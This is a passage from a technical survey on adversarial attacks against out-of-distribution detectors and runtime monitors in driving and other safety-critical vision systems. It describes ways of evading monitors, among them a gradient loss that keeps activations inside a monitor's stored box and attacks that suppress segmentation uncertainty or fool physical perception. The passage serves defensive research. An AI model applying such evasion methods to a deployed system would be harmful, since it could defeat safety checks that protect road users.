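| ROSS with fDBD | 74.3 | 74.6 | 57.1 | 58.5 |

The CIFAR-100 results fit this explanation. ODIN did better than MSP when the outliers were attacked and worse when the normal images were, while PRO showed the reverse pattern relative to fDBD. (The paper's text swaps ODIN's figures for the two directions, making it look weaker where it is stronger.) The CIFAR-10 evidence is weaker because both methods helped at least slightly in both directions.

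The reported gain of up to 40 points comes from attacks on outliers at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, ROSS with fDBD had an AUROC of 58.8%, compared with 19.6% for PRO with fDBD. When the attack altered normal images instead, ROSS led the best version of PRO by only three points. ROSS still accepted 82% of the attacked outliers at the usual threshold, and on CIFAR-100 its AUROC at 8/255 was below 50% whether the attack altered outliers or normal images.

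### Attacks that ignored the noise

The main attacks on ROSS took 40 PGD steps on the base score of a single image, without the noise, the median or the bonus. Such an attack may find only a narrow peak in the base score. The noise that ROSS adds to a CIFAR image has a typical length of 5.5, while a change of 8/255 has a length of at most 1.7, so most noisy copies would miss the peak. An attacker who knows about the noise would look for a change that raises the score of most copies.

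Stoica and colleagues tried an adaptive attack once, on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, averaging gradients over noise and using a version of ROSS with only five copies. It was weaker than the main attack, leaving AUROC about three points higher. They conclude that targeting the base score is often the best attack at this noise level, and they report that query-only attacks also failed.

A weaker adaptive attack is poor evidence of robustness, however. The main attack had already found more damaging images within the same radius, so the adaptive search didn't find the worst ones. With so few copies, its gradients may have been too noisy. A more convincing test would start from the images the main attack found, average the gradient over many fresh copies at each step, and target the median, which decides whether an image passes the gate. Until someone runs such a test, ROSS's results under attack are best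 read as upper limits, and the 40-point gain as a gain against attackers who ignore the noise. There are no results under attack for ImageNet.

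## Runtime monitors in driving and other safety-critical perception

A runtime monitor runs beside a perception network and checks, for each input, whether the rest of the system should rely on the network's output. It may use the camera image or the network's internal activations or predictions. When it raises a warning, the system switches to a fallback, such as slowing down or handing control to a person. Many monitors are OOD detectors with a fixed threshold, so their false positive rate matters more than their AUROC. Under attack, that rate is close to 100% even for a certified detector such as ProoD.

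### Missed warnings and needless stops

If a monitor accepts an image that the network misreads, the car may crash. A false alarm is usually less harmful, but frequent alarms make a system unusable, and a sudden stop on a motorway is itself dangerous.

An attacker may want a system to report too little uncertainty or too much. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, call these overconfidence and underconfidence attacks. In their example of an overconfidence attack, an attacker lowers the uncertainty reported by a system that counts a crowd for the police, and officers may then trust a count that is far too low. In their example of an underconfidence attack, an attacker raises the uncertainty of a medical system, and doctors spend time rechecking tumour outlines that the network drew correctly. The researchers implemented only overconfidence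 attacks.

Reducing both false alarms and missed dangers is difficult even without an attacker. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that a conventional monitor for a car can't be verifiable, tolerant of safe situations and sensitive to dangerous ones all at once, because combining tolerance with sensitivity requires a perception system too complex to verify. Such a system is probably also easier to attack than a simple check.

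### Monitors that store activation patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record which ReLU units in a late layer are active as a binary pattern. If four units output 2.1, 0, 0.4 and 0, the pattern is 1010. For each class, the monitor stores the patterns of all correctly classified training images. In operation, it warns if a new image's pattern is not among those stored for the predicted class.

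To reduce false alarms, the monitor can also accept patterns that differ from a stored one in up to $\gamma$ places. With $\gamma=1$, storing 1010 also admits 0010, 1110, 1000 and 1011. The table gives the results on clean MNIST digits, in percent, and its last column follows from the classifier's error rate of 1.19%.

| $\gamma$ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were misclassified | Errors caught |
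|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66 | 10.70 | 69 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 21.89 | 37 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 31.66 | 16 |

At $\gamma=2$, the monitor rarely raises a warning but misses about five out of six errors. For a stop-sign monitor on German traffic signs, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 3 reduced the share of flagged images from 32.9% to 4.6%. None of these tests included an attack.

A related monitor, Outside the Box, stores the range of values that each unit takes on the training images of a class. These ranges form a box, and the monitor rejects an image whose activations fall outside the box of its predicted class. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar (2021), in *Hack The Box*, attacked this monitor on MNIST by searching for the smallest change that would get an accepted digit rejected, or a rejected one accepted, without changing the predicted label. Two local search methods failed on the digit classifiers, but a global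 one often succeeded and kept the digits recognizable.

They also tested standard attacks on the classifier, using 100 digits, and most of the successful ones passed the monitor even though they were not designed to. In another test, they altered 300 digits with FGSM and then ran their own search on those the monitor still rejected. The monitor ended up accepting all 300. However, the search no longer required a wrong label, so this does not show that the attack fooled both the classifier and the monitor every time. They minimized the size of the change but did not fix a radius, so the result is hard to compare with attacks at, say, 8/255.

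A gradient attack would be a natural next test. If unit $j$ has the value $v_j(x)$ and the stored range $[L_j,U_j]$, an attacker can minimize

$$\sum_j\big[\max(0,\,v_j(x)-U_j)+\max(0,\,L_j-v_j(x))\big],$$

which reaches zero exactly when the activations are inside the box.

### A proof against false alarms

Monitors of this kind raised too many false alarms when Cheng tried them on a laboratory race track, where small changes in lighting could push activations outside the stored patterns. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, widened the stored ranges using interval bounds. For each training image $x$, interval bound propagation computes a range $[l_j(x),u_j(x)]$ that contains every value unit $j$ can take when each pixel value changes by at most $\Delta$. The monitor then stores

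$$L_j=\min_x l_j(x),\qquad U_j=\max_x u_j(x).$$

In the on/off version, if a unit's range includes both active and inactive values, the monitor accepts either state. The perturbation can also start at a later layer, where $\Delta$ limits the change in features instead of pixels.

No input within $\Delta$ of a training image can trigger a warning, because the range computed for that image contains the activations of every such input.

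Suppose a unit's values on the training images run from 1.0 to 3.0, and the interval bounds widen this range to between 0.7 and 3.5. An image that gives the unit a value of 3.3 triggers the ordinary monitor but not the robust one. Using the wider range reduced false alarms on the race track from 0.62% to 0.125%. Cheng reports that the detection rate for darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed roughly the same. Some other monitors had no false alarms but hardly ever raised a warning.

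The "provably robust" guarantee applies only near training images, and a new camera frame will rarely match a training frame to within a few intensity levels at every pixel. An attacker who starts from a new frame may therefore still be able to force a needless stop.

The proof also does not limit which outliers the monitor accepts. Because the robust monitor widens the ordinary monitor's ranges, it accepts every outlier that the ordinary one does and may accept more. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar found that adding a tolerance to the boxes let more adversarial digits through, which suggests that Cheng's wider ranges could have the same effect, but Cheng's experiment did not include an attacker. GOOD and ProoD instead certify limits on the scores of altered outliers, but their certificates do not cover false alarms.

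### Reconstruction monitors for driving

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, which monitors a car's camera images. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct images from normal driving. The designers fit a gamma distribution to its reconstruction errors and use it to choose a threshold that errors in normal driving should exceed only, say, 5% of the time. While the car drives, SelfOracle tracks the error over several frames and issues a warning when it exceeds the threshold.

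They tested it in the Udacity driving simulator on three steering networks, adding darkness, rain and snow that the networks had not seen in training. At the 5% threshold, the best version predicted 405 of 526 crashes and departures from the road, or 77%. It raised false alarms in 11.9% of the safe periods under the changed conditions and 4.6% under normal ones. At a 1% threshold, the last figure fell to 0.2%, but the monitor predicted only 56% of the failures. (The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false alarm rate of 1%, a combination that doesn't appear in its results.)

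There seems to be no published attack on SelfOracle, although *EvoEye* (2026) still uses it as a baseline. Attacks on reconstruction error have defeated other autoencoder detectors, and a threshold fitted to normal driving gives no protection against an attacker who chooses the image. Driving does make the attack harder, because each wrong steering command changes the next camera images, so a perturbation computed on recorded frames may stop working once the car responds to it. Testing this would require an attack that runs inside the simulator and targets the steering network and the monitor together.

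### Uncertainty in semantic segmentation

A segmentation network gives every pixel a class, such as road or pedestrian, so its monitor can map uncertainty across an image and flag only part of it. Monte Carlo dropout is one way to measure this uncertainty, but it takes time because it runs the network repeatedly. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) compares methods on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and reports 656 milliseconds per image with dropout and 59 without it. A car at 50 km/h travels about nine metres in 656 milliseconds.

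Ledda and colleagues first attacked uncertainty in ordinary classification, with CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as outliers. Their attack pushes all of the model's repeated predictions towards the class that is already most likely. At a perturbation size of 8/255, it made both five-network ensembles and networks with dropout added after training reject normal images before outliers.

For segmentation, lowering the variance between predictions directly left high uncertainty at the edges of objects, where the network has to switch from one class to another. They therefore pushed every pixel towards the most common class $c$ in the image, usually the background, by minimizing

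$$-\sum_{\omega}\log p_c(x+\delta)_\omega,$$

where $\omega$ runs over the pixels. A uniform map has no edges. With photographs from PASCAL VOC and a radius of 2/255, this reduced the uncertainty across the whole image. It is a worrying result for a monitor, because an attack that turns an object into background also removes the uncertainty that might have revealed the error. But Ledda and colleagues show only two example images and give no detection rate, so the size of the effect on a working monitor is unknown.

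*Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) and *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) train a detector on uncertainty measures to recognize images altered to attack segmentation networks. *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019) instead redraws the scene from the predicted classes and looks for differences from the original. The paper tests this method on 500 attacked images from Cityscapes and 1,000 from BDD100K, a collection of driving videos, using two attacks designed against segmentation networks. An attacker who knows about the monitor would also try to keep the uncertainty low or the redrawn image close to the original.

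The closest evidence from medicine is the attack on RODEO's detector for head scans, but that test had no diagnostic network for the detector to monitor.

### Painted roads, patches and altered signs

All these attacks change pixel values after the camera has recorded them, so the attacker needs access to the digital image. A physical attack changes the scene or disturbs the sensor.

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a monitor in the CARLA driving simulator against lines painted on the road to steer a car off course. The car used a single network to turn camera images into driving commands. The lines caused a crash in 69 of 105 drives, and the monitor detected the attack in all 105. However, the lines were designed to fool only the driving network, and Cai and Koutsoukos leave open how to design an attack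 that also fools the monitor.

Most physical attacks have targeted perception alone. For example, Sehwag and colleagues printed logos and custom signs, an approach that *DARTS* (2018) also describes. *TPatch* (2024) uses a patch that is harmless until a sound disturbs the camera. In outdoor tests with real vehicles, its best success rates over 150 consecutive frames were 100% for hiding an object and 86.4% for making the system detect one that wasn't there.

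Some monitors look for such attacks. ADAV, from *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024), compares the objects found in one frame with those in an earlier frame. It should work well against a patch that suddenly makes a car disappear, but may have less to compare if the patch hides the car from the moment it comes into view. *AD²* (2026), again in CARLA, proposes a detector for digitally added ghost objects, electromagnetic interference and blur caused by sound, but assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

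*You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) comes closest to a physical attack on a monitor. It designs patches to escape a network trained to recognize adversarial patches. No published physical attack seems to have defeated a runtime monitor in a driving system, but this lack of attacks is weak evidence of security because few researchers appear to have tried one.

### Catching errors instead of novelty

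*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor should reject inputs that the model gets wrong, whether or not they are novel. The paper calls these inputs out-of-model-scope. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the correct one, the ideal monitor accepts exactly the inputs for which $f(x)=\Omega(x)$.

One of their arguments is that "out-of-distribution" has no clear boundary. When they brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, with no clear step at which the images stopped being in-distribution. Their other argument is that a model can be right about unusual inputs and wrong about familiar ones.

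To measure the difference, they simulated a perfect OOD detector in 54 scenarios, combining 27 sets of outliers with two network designs. Even when the outliers belonged to new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the model's errors, all of them on normal images. The share it misses depends on the proportion of outliers in the input. If a model is wrong on 5% of normal images and on every outlier, a perfect OOD detector catches 95% of the errors when half the inputs are outliers, but 17% when one in a hundred is.

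The choice of definition also affects what counts as robustness. Suppose an attack alters 1,000 road signs, and the classifier mislabels 600 of them. The monitor rejects 500 of the mislabelled signs and 100 of the 400 labelled correctly. If every altered sign counts as an outlier, the monitor catches 60% of them. By Guérin and colleagues' definition, it catches 83% of the errors and needlessly rejects 25% of the correctly labelled signs.

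This offers an answer to the earlier dispute about altered normal images. The monitor should accept an altered stop sign if the classifier still labels it correctly and reject it otherwise. A proper test then needs a joint attack on the classifier and the monitor, like the one that defeated TriScore, but Guérin and colleagues attacked only the classifier. Tramèr's limit on robust detection applies to this goal too. The monitor should still reject every outlier from a new class, because any label the classifier gives it is wrong.

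Driving needs a further adjustment because there is often no single correct steering angle. The SelfOracle evaluation handled this by counting crashes and departures from the road, so it already measured failures rather than novelty. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the error-based definition for classifiers, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies it to aircraft that land using cameras.

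### Safety standards

For road vehicles, the most relevant document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers safety-related AI systems in series-production vehicles except mopeds, and addresses unsafe behaviour caused by, for example, inadequate outputs. ISO describes it as a guide to the properties that can support a safety case, without details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. This public description includes no test or error rate for a monitor under attack, though the full text may contain one. By February 2026, ISO had listed the document as due for revision.

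The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance on runtime monitoring. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), the guidance distinguishes between monitoring a network's input, its output and its "situation representation", meaning its internal picture of the scene. The paper describes established methods for monitoring the input and output. For the situation representation, it proposes a check that discards a prediction if the features it should rely on are missing. The paper's account of the guidance covers what to monitor but gives no performance requirement under attack. The proposed check would also need testing under attack, because an attacker can alter the internal features it uses.
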